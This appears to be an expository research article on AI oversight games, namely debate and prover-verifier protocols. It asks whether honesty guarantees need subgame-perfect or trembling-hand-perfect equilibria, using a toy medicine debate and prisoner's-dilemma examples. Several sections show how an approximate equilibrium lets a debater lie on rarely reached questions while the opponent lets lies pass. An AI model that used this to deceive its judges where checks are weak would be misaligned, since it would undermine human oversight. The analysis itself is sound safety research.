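# Rarely reached branches in AI oversight games: do honesty guarantees for debate and prover-verifier protocols need subgame perfection, and can training deliver it?

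## What is an oversight game, and which parts of it are off the path?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One family of proposals turns supervision into an oversight game, in which one or two strong AI systems argue about a claim under fixed rules and a weaker judge gives a verdict. The verdict sets the payoffs on which the systems train. In *debate*, two systems oppose each other, while in a *prover-verifier protocol*, a strong, untrusted system tries to convince a weaker, trusted one.

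Researchers have proved that good play leads to correct answers in several such games. "Good play" here means an *equilibrium*, roughly a state in which no player gains by changing only its own behaviour. Game theory has many kinds of equilibrium, and some differ only in what they require at points that play seldom or never reaches. Those points matter a lot in an oversight game because they include the moment just after a player lies.

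### Why a weak judge would ask for an argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by whether a human can perform them or judge the result. A system can learn the tasks a human can perform by imitation. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are ones a human cannot perform but can recognise when done well. In a third group, the human cannot reliably judge the result either. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for the human to see, a critic may point to a flaw that isn't real, and a reply to the critic may be flawed in turn, and so on.

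Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, note that human approval of single moves could not have trained AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because some of its moves looked strange or wrong to experts. But even a novice can judge a finished game by counting the score. One copy of a strong program can therefore propose a move, a second copy can answer it, and the two can play on to the end. Debate applies the same method to statements instead of moves. It relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

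In their own small first test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the correct digit won 88.9% of the time.

An alternative that needs only one model is *consultancy*, in which the model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In the experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to argue the wrong side half the time. Debate can help when the debaters see a text that the judge cannot, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that gains were smaller in earlier tests in mathematics, coding and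 logic.

### Counting primes and finding a blue plus

In a *recursive debate*, the debaters split a claim into subclaims and pursue only one of them at each level, until what remains is small enough for a human to judge. The first debater is customarily called Alice and the second Bob. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100. There are actually 25, with 15 below 50 and 10 above. Her counts for the two halves must add up to 26, so at least one of them is also false. If she says there are 11 in the upper half, Bob challenges that count. Alice then has to split the 11, and she says there are six between 50 and 75 and five between 75 and 100. There are only four between 75 and 100, so Bob challenges the five. After a few more halvings, a single number remains, perhaps 91, which Alice must claim is prime. The judge finds that 91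 is 7 times 13, so Alice loses.

For numbers up to about a billion (2^30), thirty halvings, some addition and one primality check settle the debate, although the full argument tree has a billion leaves. One path, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole tree. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if a Boolean circuit can compute the right answer, the number of bits of the debate that the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size.

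The problem is that the one path played is trustworthy only because Bob would have pointed elsewhere if the lie had been elsewhere. So trusting it depends on what Bob would have done in branches that were never played.

Prover-verifier protocols have one arguing party instead of two. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a prover and a verifier on images, some of which contain a blue plus sign. The verifier must correctly say whether there is a plus, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier says "yes", even if that answer is wrong. They learned a protocol in which the prover sends coordinates and the verifier examines that spot. If the image contains a plus, the prover sends its location and the verifier accepts. If not, the prover sends the location of the most plus-like patch it can find, and the verifier rejects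 it.

The verifier in this kind of game should be *complete*, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. Soundness therefore covers every message that any prover could send, but training exposes the verifier only to the messages its own prover sent, so this game also has parts that training never visits.

### A debate small enough to draw

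An *extensive-form game* is a game of several moves drawn as a tree. Each node is a point where a player or chance moves, each branch is a possible move, and each leaf is an ending with payoffs. Oversight protocols fit this form easily. Kovařík and Carey define debate as an extensive-form game in which chance draws the state of the world, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes any oversight protocol as a rooted tree of messages with verdicts at its leaves.

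In a small example debate about medicines, chance draws a question of the form "How well does this drug work?" The question is a common one 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time. Alice either answers honestly ("modestly") or lies ("very well"), and she supports her answer with two subclaims, each about one study. Both subclaims are true if she is honest, and exactly one is false if she lies. Bob then accepts the answer or challenges one subclaim. If Bob challenges, Alice defends or withdraws that subclaim, and the judge looks up the study it is about. The numbers are Alice's payoffs, and Bob's are the negatives of these.

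```
Chance draws a question: common (0.99) or rare (0.01)
(the same tree follows either question)

Alice answers
|
|-- honestly --> Bob, node H
|     |-- accepts .................................. +1/2
|     |-- challenges either subclaim --> Alice
|           |-- defends it; judge upholds it ....... +1
|           |-- withdraws it ....................... -1
|
|-- with a lie --> Bob, node L
      |-- accepts .................................. +1
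      |-- challenges the true subclaim --> Alice
      |     |-- defends it; judge upholds it ....... +1
      |     |-- withdraws it ....................... -1
      |-- challenges the false subclaim --> Alice
            |-- defends it; judge rejects it ....... -1
            |-- withdraws it ....................... -1
```

The judge sees only the answer and, if Bob challenges it, one study. Alice gets 1 if the judge accepts "very well" but only 1/2 if the judge accepts "modestly", because the judge prefers the stronger answer. This difference tempts her to exaggerate. She also gets 1 if a subclaim survives a challenge, so Bob loses by challenging honest answers. Payoffs range from −1 to 1, as in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025).

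The judge is not a player. Kovařík and Carey recommend treating the judge as part of the rules, and the tree follows them. It also supposes that the judge never errs, which is generous. (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops that assumption and works with two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human carries the check out wrongly.)

### Strategies, and the nodes they never visit

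A *strategy* is a complete plan that gives a move, or a probability for each possible move, at every node where the player might have to act, whether or not play ever gets there. In *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, Apt and Simon (2022) point out the oddity that a strategy even covers nodes that the player's own earlier moves rule out. If Alice's plan begins with "answer honestly", it must still specify what she would do if she had lied and Bob had challenged her. Apt and Simon show how to remove these entries, but solution concepts stronger than Nash equilibrium require them.

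Once each player has a strategy, every node has a *reach probability*, the probability that play arrives there. Suppose Alice always answers honestly and defends whatever is true, while Bob accepts honest answers and challenges the false subclaim of any lie. Play then goes from the question to an honest answer to an acceptance, and stops. It visits two of the players' six decision nodes for each question. The other four are *off the path*, meaning that their reach probability is zero.

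Those four nodes are Bob's response to a lie and Alice's three defences, so the entire debate is off the path when everyone plays honestly.

If Alice lies one time in fifty, node L has reach probability 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 on the common question and 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one play in five thousand, on the rare one. Such a node is now on the path but *rarely reached*.

Both players see everything in this tree. Often a player does not, and the nodes that the player cannot tell apart form an *information set*. The player's plan must prescribe the same behaviour at every node in the set. Suppose Bob can tell that Alice has lied but not which subclaim is false. His node L becomes two nodes in one information set, "first subclaim false" and "second subclaim false", and if both are equally likely, he can do no better than toss a coin. With five subclaims, one of them false, a random pick would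 expose the lie one time in five, and Alice's average payoff from lying would be 3/5, which is more than she gets from honesty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of this difficulty in debate. A debater divides the range below a large number into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is composite, so both debaters know that one of the claims is false, but neither can feasibly find out which.

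A *subgame* is a node and everything below it, provided that the player can identify that node and no information set is split. In the tree as drawn, every decision node starts a subgame, including the one where Bob hears a lie on the rare question. If the flaw is hidden from Bob, he can't tell the two nodes in his information set apart, so neither starts a subgame.

### Equilibrium on the tree

A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can raise its own expected payoff by changing its own strategy alone. The honest pair above is one. Alice gets 1/2, but would get −1 if she lied, because Bob would challenge the false subclaim. Bob gets −1/2, but would get −1 if he challenged honest answers.

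In an *epsilon-Nash equilibrium*, no player can raise their expected payoff, calculated before play starts, by more than epsilon by switching strategies. Suppose Bob challenges one honest answer in ten. Each of those challenges lowers his payoff by 1/2, so he loses 0.05 on average, and the pair of strategies is a 0.05-Nash equilibrium. Because the expected payoff is calculated before play starts, a mistake counts only in proportion to how often play reaches the point where the player would make it.

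Debate is *zero-sum*: whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In a finite two-player game of this kind all Nash equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, the *value* of the game, and it is also the most that the player can guarantee against any opponent. The value of the little debate is 1/2 for Alice. Honest answers and sound defences secure her that much, and Bob can hold her to it. (The prover-verifier game is not zero-sum, since prover and verifier both want a "yes" when "yes" is true.)

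In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to a strategy, a follower sees it and responds as well as possible, and the leader chooses with that response in mind. Who leads can decide who wins. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so if the players move in turn, the second can always win. On the debate tree, if Alice leads, her best choice is to commit to honesty, because Bob would respond to a commitment to lying by exposing the lies. Bob's best response to honesty may still prescribe anything at node L, since an honest Alice never sends him there.

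### What an honesty guarantee is

An *honesty guarantee* is a theorem that, in every equilibrium of type E, the answer is correct on all but a small share of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the success of a debate protocol in nearly these terms. The word "every" matters because a game can have both good and bad equilibria, and nobody can choose which one training finds.

In the little debate, Alice answers both questions honestly in every Nash equilibrium, so the game has a guarantee with E = Nash. To see why, suppose she lied with positive probability on either question in an equilibrium. Play would then sometimes reach node L, where Bob would have to respond as well as he can, and each lie would give Alice a payoff of −1. She would get at least 1/2 by answering honestly and defending her answers honestly, so lying cannot be part of an equilibrium.

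Published guarantees, and hoped-for ones, differ in their choice of E. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria. Kovařík and Carey also quantify over Nash equilibria, and distinguish debates that track the truth in every possible world from those that do so on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which the answering debater leads. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents honesty in its protocol as a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the opponent does, and claims this for each question rather than on average.

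All of these concern only the answer. Holland and colleagues show that a debater with many ways to win can choose among them so that the transcript also leaks information about another subject, without making the verdict any less correct.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

A well-known weakness of Nash equilibrium in games with several moves is that it allows threats that are not credible. Apt and Simon discuss the Ultimatum game, in which player 1 demands a percentage of some good and player 2 accepts or rejects. If player 2 rejects, both get nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 demands 60, and player 2 plans to accept 60 and reject anything higher. Rejecting 61 would leave player 2 with nothing instead of 39, so the threat to do so is not credible. But it doesn't lower player 2's payoff in this equilibrium, because player 1 never demands 61.

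Something similar can happen on the debate tree. Suppose Alice keeps her honest strategy and Bob accepts honest answers, but he plans to respond to a lie, at node L, by tossing a coin to decide which subclaim to challenge, even though he can see which one is false. A lie would then win Alice 1 half the time and lose her 1 the other half, for an average of 0, which is less than the 1/2 she gets for honesty. So she has no reason to lie. Improving Bob's plan at L wouldn't raise his expected payoff either, because play never reaches L. The pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But if play did reach L, Bob would abandon the coin, because challenging the false subclaim gives him 1 and tossing the coin gives him 0 on average.

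If Bob plans to expose a lie with probability f and otherwise let Alice win, her expected payoff from lying is 1 − 2f, which is at most 1/2 when f is at least 1/4. An exact Nash equilibrium therefore requires him to expose only one lie in four, though he is able to expose them all. Similarly, Alice need only plan to defend an honest answer three times in four when Bob challenges it, since he then gains nothing by challenging.

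The Ultimatum threat differs from Bob's coin in that rejecting 61 hurts both players. No plan can do that in a zero-sum game, because whatever is bad for Bob is good for Alice. Idle plans in debate are therefore weaknesses rather than threats. Bob plays worse than he could at the node where his strong play keeps Alice honest, and this doesn't lower his payoff.

Irving and colleagues worried about this region of the game from the start. They conceded that no practical system will play optimally, so what matters is how debaters behave near equilibrium. They also described a cycle that training might fall into, in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Which type of equilibrium does a given honesty guarantee need, and which type does training reach?

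## How little does an approximate Nash equilibrium demand in rarely reached branches?

Training two debaters until neither improves much produces, at best, an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with some small epsilon. When payoffs run from −1 to 1, an epsilon of 0.01 is strict for the average debate. But in a branch that play reaches once in a thousand debates, a player can do anything and lower their expected payoff by at most 0.002, which is well within epsilon.

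### A mistake counts only as often as play reaches it

Take a node, or an information set, that play reaches with probability p, and suppose that Bob moves there. His expected payoff is the sum of two parts, a split that *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) uses in its proofs:

expected payoff = p × (average payoff when play reaches the node) + (1 − p) × (average payoff when it does not)

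Now let Bob improve his play at this node and below it, and change nothing else. Play still reaches the node with probability p, because everything before it is as it was, and the second part of the sum stays the same. If the improvement is worth g to him once play has arrived, his expected payoff rises by p × g. In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium no change of strategy may gain him more than epsilon, so p × g is at most epsilon, and therefore

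g ≤ epsilon / p.

This is the most payoff that Bob can be giving up at the node. With epsilon at 0.01 and p at one in a thousand, the bound is 10. Debate payoffs run from −1 to 1, so nobody can lose more than 2, and the bound excludes nothing. Bob could surrender every debate in this branch, even those he could have won, and lower his average payoff by at most 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, a fifth of what the definition allows.

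The bound limits Bob's loss per visit only when p is greater than epsilon/2, which here is one debate in 200. If play reaches the branch once in a hundred debates, he can still lose 1 per visit, the difference between a win and a draw. If play reaches it in half of all debates, he can lose at most 0.02 per visit.

The allowance covers all branches together. Bob uses it up if he gives up completely in five branches that are each reached in one debate in a thousand. If a hundred such branches made up a tenth of all debates, he would have to play most of them reasonably well, but he could give up in any five.

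Suppose Alice lies one time in a hundred in the debate about medicines. On the rare question, play then reaches node L, where Bob hears a lie, with probability 0.0001. Accepting every lie there lowers his expected payoff by 0.0002. Doing the same on the common question would lower it by 0.0198, more than a 0.01-Nash equilibrium allows.

### Why play seldom gets there

An epsilon-Nash equilibrium also requires that Alice can gain at most epsilon by changing her strategy. A weak plan for Bob at L might tempt her to lie more often, depending on why L is rare.

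*Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020) writes the probability of reaching a node as a product, with one factor for each player and one for chance. Each factor is the probability that the player, or chance, makes all of its own moves on the way to the node. For L on the rare question, the product is 0.01 (chance draws the question) × 0.01 (Alice lies) × 1 (Bob has not moved yet) = 0.0001. Bob's loss at L is weighted by this whole product. But if Alice switches to a strategy that always lies, her own factor becomes 1, so her gain at L is weighted by the product of the remaining factors, which is 0.01 on the rare question and 0.99 on the common one.

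When chance makes the node rare, both weights are small, so an approximate equilibrium barely constrains either player there. Suppose Alice always answers honestly and Bob plans to accept every lie on the rare question. Lying there would give Alice 1 instead of 1/2, but the question comes up once in a hundred debates, so she would gain only 0.005 on average. These strategies form a 0.01-Nash equilibrium, although an exact one would require Bob to expose at least a quarter of the lies.

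A 0.01-Nash equilibrium also allows worse behavior. Suppose Alice lies every time she gets the rare question, and Bob exposes half of these lies, so the other half succeed. Her average payoff on that question is 0, when honesty would earn her 1/2, so she loses 0.005 averaged over all debates. Bob also gets 0 on that question, when he could get 1 by exposing every lie, so he loses 0.01. Neither loses more than 0.01, so this is also a 0.01-Nash equilibrium.

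When Alice herself keeps play away from the node, however, an approximate equilibrium demands almost as much as an exact one. On the common question she avoids L because lying would not raise her payoff. Bob never hears a lie, so his own payoff gives him no reason to plan for one. But Alice could choose L at any time. If Bob would expose a share f of her lies, lying on every common question would raise her payoff by 0.99 × (1/2 − 2f). For this gain to be at most 0.01, f must be at least 0.245, compared with 0.25 in the exact equilibrium.

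Even an exact Nash equilibrium demands much less of Bob than his best play. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017) point out in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* that a player in a Nash equilibrium may fail to profit from an opponent's mistake and may even give back everything the mistake was worth. When Alice makes the mistake of lying, Bob gains 3/2 if he exposes the lie. If he exposes only one lie in four, he gives back the whole 3/2 on average.

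Finally, play reaches some nodes only if both players deviate from their strategies. One is Alice's decision after she has lied and Bob has challenged the true subclaim. Alice's strategy is to be honest, and Bob's is to expose any lie, which rules out challenging the true subclaim. At this node, Alice might plan to withdraw the true subclaim and so lose a debate she would otherwise win. Neither player can reach the node by deviating alone, so her plan affects neither player's incentives, and even an exact Nash equilibrium permits it. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) notes that a Nash equilibrium can prescribe irrational play at information sets reached with zero probability, even in zero-sum games.

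The table below gives the minimum each plan must achieve. Each row weakens one plan and leaves the rest of the honest strategy pair unchanged.

| Node | What keeps play away | Demand in an exact Nash equilibrium | Demand in a 0.01-Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob hears a lie, common question | Alice is honest | Expose 25% | Expose 24.5% |
| Bob hears a lie, rare question | Alice is honest; chance seldom draws the question | Expose 25% | None |
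| Alice faces a challenge to an honest answer, common question | Bob accepts honest answers | Defend 75% | Defend 74.5% |
| Alice faces a challenge to an honest answer, rare question | Bob accepts honest answers; chance seldom draws the question | Defend 75% | Defend 25% |
| Alice has lied and Bob has challenged the true subclaim | Both players' strategies | None | None |

In longer games, nodes of the kind in the last row are the great majority. Suppose Alice and Bob alternate for ten moves, with two options at each move, and each has a definite plan. The tree has 1,024 endings. Alice can reach 32 of them by changing only her own moves, and Bob can reach 32 by changing only his. Both sets include the ending where neither player deviates. The other 961 endings require both players to depart from their plans.

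### Conduct that no exact equilibrium supports

A small epsilon doesn't in general keep play close to an exact equilibrium, so we can't assume that all this is harmless. The standard counterexample is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting therefore gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

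The players play exactly 100 rounds and care about their average payoff. In the last round, their choices can't affect later play, so both defect. Cooperation in round 99 therefore can't earn a reward in round 100, so both defect then too, and so on back to the start. Every exact Nash equilibrium leads to defection in all 100 rounds and an average payoff of 0.

Now suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects in every round after that. The best deviation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when it is too late for the other to retaliate. This gains 1 in total, or 0.01 per round on average. (Defecting one round earlier gains 1 and then forfeits 2.) So these strategies form a 0.01-Nash equilibrium, in which both players cooperate throughout and get 2 per round instead of 0.

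Play always reaches the last round, but that round makes up only a hundredth of the average payoff, so a mistake there counts as little as a mistake in a branch that play reaches once in a hundred games. Mailath and colleagues get the same effect from discounting. If a payoff one round later is worth only 99% as much, the gain of 1 from defecting after 459 rounds is worth less than 0.01 at the start. A player who has reached the last round still gains the full 1 by defecting, so an equilibrium concept that measures the gain from that point rules out the cooperation.

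The idea comes from economics. Radner (1980), in *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives*, studied an industry in which a few firms repeatedly choose their output for a known number of periods. As Vienneau (2013) explains in *Perfect Competition Is The Same As Monopoly If You Do The Math*, each firm can base its output on all the firms' past output, and it settles for an average profit within epsilon of the best it could get. Radner found that, even with no mechanism to enforce an agreement, if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are epsilon-equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given duration. If the number of firms is large relative to the industry's lifetime, all the equilibria are close to the competitive one.

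*Cooperation for pennies* (Conlon, 1996) showed that in a class of finitely repeated games, a very small tolerance epsilon supports full cooperation until very near the end.

There is also some evidence that real players settle on this kind of equilibrium. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) starts from a later result of Radner's for the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gets 10 for mutual cooperation, y for mutual defection, x for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. A player who plans to cooperate until the last of T rounds averages at most (x + y − 10)/T less per round than the best response would, whichever round the opponent has chosen to defect in. The player loses y by cooperating in the round when the opponent defects, and x − 10 by not defecting one round earlier. With x = 14, y = 4 and 60 rounds, the average loss is at most about 0.13 per round, on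 payoffs of around 10.

Friedman and Oprea had pairs of students play prisoner's dilemmas in 60-second periods. When the students could switch at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When they had one choice per period, it was close to zero. Further sessions divided the 60 seconds into between 2 and 60 rounds. Cooperation stayed low with 2 or 4 rounds and approached the continuous level with 60. A formula derived from epsilon-equilibria predicted the medians well. This isn't a clean test of epsilon-equilibrium in general, because Friedman and Oprea chose a class of strategies that resembled what their subjects had already done, and they acknowledge that many other epsilon-equilibria exist. But the subjects did not learn to play the exact equilibrium, even with more than thirty periods of practice.

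How small epsilon must be to prevent this depends on the length of the game. Mailath and colleagues note that Radner lets the number of periods grow as epsilon falls. In a dilemma of 100 rounds, the strategies above stop being an epsilon-Nash equilibrium once epsilon is below 0.01. Whether a tolerance is small therefore depends on the part of the game with the least weight in the payoff, which in an oversight game may be a very rare question.

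### A ceiling on lying in zero-sum games

The two prisoners depart so far from the exact equilibrium because both gain by it. Two debaters in a zero-sum game can't both gain, which limits how often Alice can lie.

Kovařík and Carey observe that once the question and answers are fixed, the arguments that follow form a zero-sum game with a definite value. The value of an answer to Alice is therefore what she gets if both debaters argue as well as possible from there. The *honesty gap* D is the value of an honest answer minus the value of the best dishonest one. In the little debate, an honest answer is worth 1/2 and a lie is worth −1, so D is 3/2.

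Let v be the value of the whole game and q the total probability, over all questions, that Alice lies. Suppose the two strategies form an epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

1. Alice has some strategy that secures her at least v, whatever Bob does. Her present strategy can't be worse than that one by more than epsilon, so her present payoff is at least v − epsilon.
2. Let Bob switch to a strategy that argues optimally after every answer. Against it, each lie earns Alice at least D less than honesty would, so she gets at most v − qD. The switch has therefore lowered her payoff by at least qD − epsilon, and raised Bob's by the same amount. In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium he can't gain more than epsilon by switching, so qD − epsilon ≤ epsilon.

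Rearranging gives

q ≤ 2 × epsilon / D.

If Bob can't see which of the two subclaims is false and has to toss a coin, a lie is worth 0 to Alice and D is 0.5. With epsilon at 0.01, she then lies in at most 4% of debates. If Bob can see which subclaim is false, D is 3/2 and she lies in at most 1.33% of debates. This second bound can't be improved, because if Alice lies in 1.33% of debates and Bob exposes five lies out of eight, each player loses exactly 0.01 compared with their best response.

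The ceiling rises quickly as D shrinks. With three subclaims and a flaw that Bob can't locate, a lie is worth 1/3, D is 1/6 and the ceiling is 12%. With four subclaims, a lie is worth 1/2, the same as honesty, and there is no ceiling. If the judge then raised the reward for an honest answer from 0.5 to 0.51, Alice would always be honest in an exact equilibrium. But D would be only 0.01 and the ceiling 200%, which excludes nothing. Alice could lie in every debate and lose only 0.01 by it. A designer who proves that honesty is strictly best has therefore proved very little unless the size of D is also known.

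Even with a large gap, the bound limits only the *total* amount of lying, so Alice can concentrate her lies where they reduce her payoff least. For a question that comes up with probability r, the bound implies only that she lies on at most a share 2 × epsilon / (rD) of its occurrences. For the rare medicine question this is 133%, so the bound allows the equilibrium above, in which she lied about it every time. To hold lies to 4% on a question that comes up once in a million debates, with D at 0.5, epsilon would have to be one hundred-millionth.

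Both steps of the proof rely on the game being zero-sum, so the argument doesn't apply to the prover-verifier game with the blue plus signs.

The second step also assumes that Bob could switch to a strategy that plays well after a lie, even if he doesn't play well there now. In theory he always can, because the definition of equilibrium compares his strategy with every other strategy in the tree, including those that no training would find. But if Bob faces a false claim about the factors of a huge number, the tree contains a winning reply that he has no feasible way to find. Two trained debaters may therefore reach a point where neither finds any improvement, while Alice lies far more often than 2 × epsilon / D. For trained debaters, D has to be the gap against the best play that Bob could learn.

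Bob's ability to play that branch is also the one he can lose with the least effect on his payoff. If Alice lies in fewer than one debate in 200, Bob can let every lie pass and still be within 0.01 of his best response. Alice could then gain a lot by lying more on the common question, so the pair would no longer be a 0.01-Nash equilibrium. But Bob gains almost nothing by improving until she starts lying more, which is how the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared begins.

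## What do subgame perfection and trembling hands add?

Bob can let a lie pass and lose almost nothing because a Nash equilibrium evaluates his whole plan once, before play starts. Economists have tried two fixes. Subgame perfection requires good play from every point of the game onward. Trembling-hand perfection makes the players err now and then, so that every part of the game is sometimes reached. Both began as conditions on exact equilibria, and later versions allow near-optimal play.

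### Optimal play in every subgame

A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. In the debate about medicines, every decision starts a subgame, so we can work backwards from the end. If Bob challenges a true subclaim, Alice gets 1 by defending it and −1 by withdrawing it, so she must plan to defend it, even after a lie. If he challenges the false one, she gets −1 either way, so either choice is optimal. When Bob hears a lie, he gets 1 by challenging the false subclaim and −1 by accepting, so he must plan to challenge it. After an honest answer he accepts, because a challenge would lower his payoff by a further 1/2. Alice therefore answers honestly, since she gets 1/2 for honesty and −1 for lying.

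An exact Nash equilibrium requires Bob to expose one lie in four. Subgame perfection requires him to expose every lie, on both the rare question and the common one. It also constrains what Alice does after she has lied and Bob has challenged the true subclaim, which Nash equilibrium leaves open. The answers don't change, since Alice was already honest in every exact Nash equilibrium of this game. Subgame perfection only adds that the debaters play optimally after a deviation.

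Subgame perfection adds less when a player can't observe every move. Suppose Alice chooses in a single move between the honest answer, a lie whose first subclaim is false and a lie whose second subclaim is false. Bob can tell that she has lied but not which subclaim is false. His decision after a lie then covers two nodes that he can't tell apart, so no subgame starts there. If he plans to accept half of all lies and to challenge each subclaim a quarter of the time, either lie earns Alice 1/2 on average. She has no reason to lie, and the two strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But accepting a lie is a poor plan, because it gives Bob −1 for certain, while challenging one of the two subclaims at random gives him 0 on average.

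The result even depends on how we draw the game tree. If Alice decides to lie in one move and chooses which subclaim to falsify in the next, a subgame starts at the second move. Subgame perfection then requires Bob to toss a fair coin, although nobody's options or information have changed.

Reinhard Selten, who introduced subgame perfection in 1965, came back to the problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). He conceded that his definition didn't remove every difficulty with the unreached parts of a game, and that calling it "perfect" had been premature.

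### Beliefs about a lie that nobody expected

What Bob should do at a decision that covers two nodes depends on how likely he thinks each node is. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made these beliefs part of the equilibrium. A *sequential equilibrium* consists of strategies and, for every information set, a belief that assigns a probability to each node in it. At each information set, the player's strategy for the rest of the game must be optimal given the belief held there.

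Bayes' rule derives beliefs from the strategies wherever play arrives with positive probability, but elsewhere it would divide zero by zero. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, describe the beliefs there as the limit of the beliefs computed from nearby strategies that give every move positive probability, as those strategies approach the original ones. If Alice makes the first kind of lie with probability 0.001 and the second with probability 0.003, Bob should put probability 1/4 on the first kind when she lies. Repeatedly dividing both probabilities by ten doesn't change this, so his belief in the limit is also 1/4.

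Other ratios give other limits, so any belief is permissible in this example. But whatever Bob believes, he gets at least 0 on average by challenging the subclaim he thinks more likely to be false and −1 by accepting. Accepting is therefore never optimal, which rules out the plan to accept half of all lies.

In equilibrium, Bob must then think the two subclaims equally likely to be false. If he thought the first more likely to be false, he would always challenge it, and Alice could win by falsifying the second. He must also challenge each subclaim at least a quarter of the time, or Alice would earn more by falsifying the one he neglects than by being honest.

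(A stricter variant, strong sequential equilibrium, appears in work on prover-verifier protocols.)

### Making every move happen

Selten's own fix does not use explicit beliefs. It uses *perturbed games*, which are copies of the game in which players must give every action at least some small probability. Farina and Gatti (2017), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, treat each information set as if a separate agent of the player acted there and could make its own mistakes. A *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, also called extensive-form perfect in game trees, is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

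Suppose every action in the original debate, in which Bob sees the flaw, must have probability at least 0.05. Alice then lies in at least 5% of debates on each question. When Bob hears a lie, he has three options, and exposing it is strictly the best. He therefore challenges the false subclaim with probability 90%, and accepts the lie or challenges the true subclaim with probability 5% each. He does the same on the rare question, because an exact equilibrium rules out any avoidable loss, even at a rarely reached node. As the minimum probability falls towards zero, his rate of exposure rises towards 100%.

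The mistakes have to happen separately at each decision. Suppose instead that Alice chose a complete plan and sometimes picked the wrong one. "Answer honestly, but defend a true subclaim if I have lied" and "answer honestly, but withdraw it if I have lied" earn the same against anything Bob does, because Alice answers honestly under both and never reaches the point where they differ. So mistakes in choosing plans can't show that withdrawing is worse. Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, warn that perfection defined on complete plans does not prevent poor play off the equilibrium path.

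Trembles also break ties, sometimes in ways a designer may not want. Suppose the judge gave Alice 1, not 1/2, for an honest answer that Bob accepts. Bob would then get −1 whether he accepted the answer or challenged it and she defended it, so he could do either in a sequential equilibrium. But if Alice withdraws a true subclaim by mistake with probability t, a challenge gives him −1 + 2t. He must then challenge every honest answer in every perturbed game, and so also in the limit, where she no longer makes the mistake. For almost every choice of payoffs there are no such ties, and sequential and extensive-form perfect equilibria coincide, but debates that end in a plain win or loss have many ties.

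Trembles can remove bad equilibria in practical problems from computer networks. In *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents*, Collet, Fraigniaud and Penna (2016) studied tasks such as giving every computer in a network a colour that differs from its neighbours' colours. Each computer proposes a colour at random, though it may favour the colours it prefers, and keeps it if no neighbour has proposed the same one. Some Nash equilibria of this game take arbitrarily many rounds, because neighbours can keep repeating choices that block each other. Trembling-hand perfect equilibria avoid this deadlock, and Collet and colleagues prove that one exists for a large class of such tasks.

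In an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, a player allows for its own future mistakes. Suppose Bob can expose a lie in one step, by naming the false subclaim, or in two steps, by announcing a challenge and then naming it. Both routes win if he names the right subclaim, but he might slip at the second step, so extensive-form perfection requires the one-step route. In the *quasi-perfect equilibrium* that Eric van Damme proposed in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984), a player allows for the opponent's future mistakes but not its own, so Bob may take either route.

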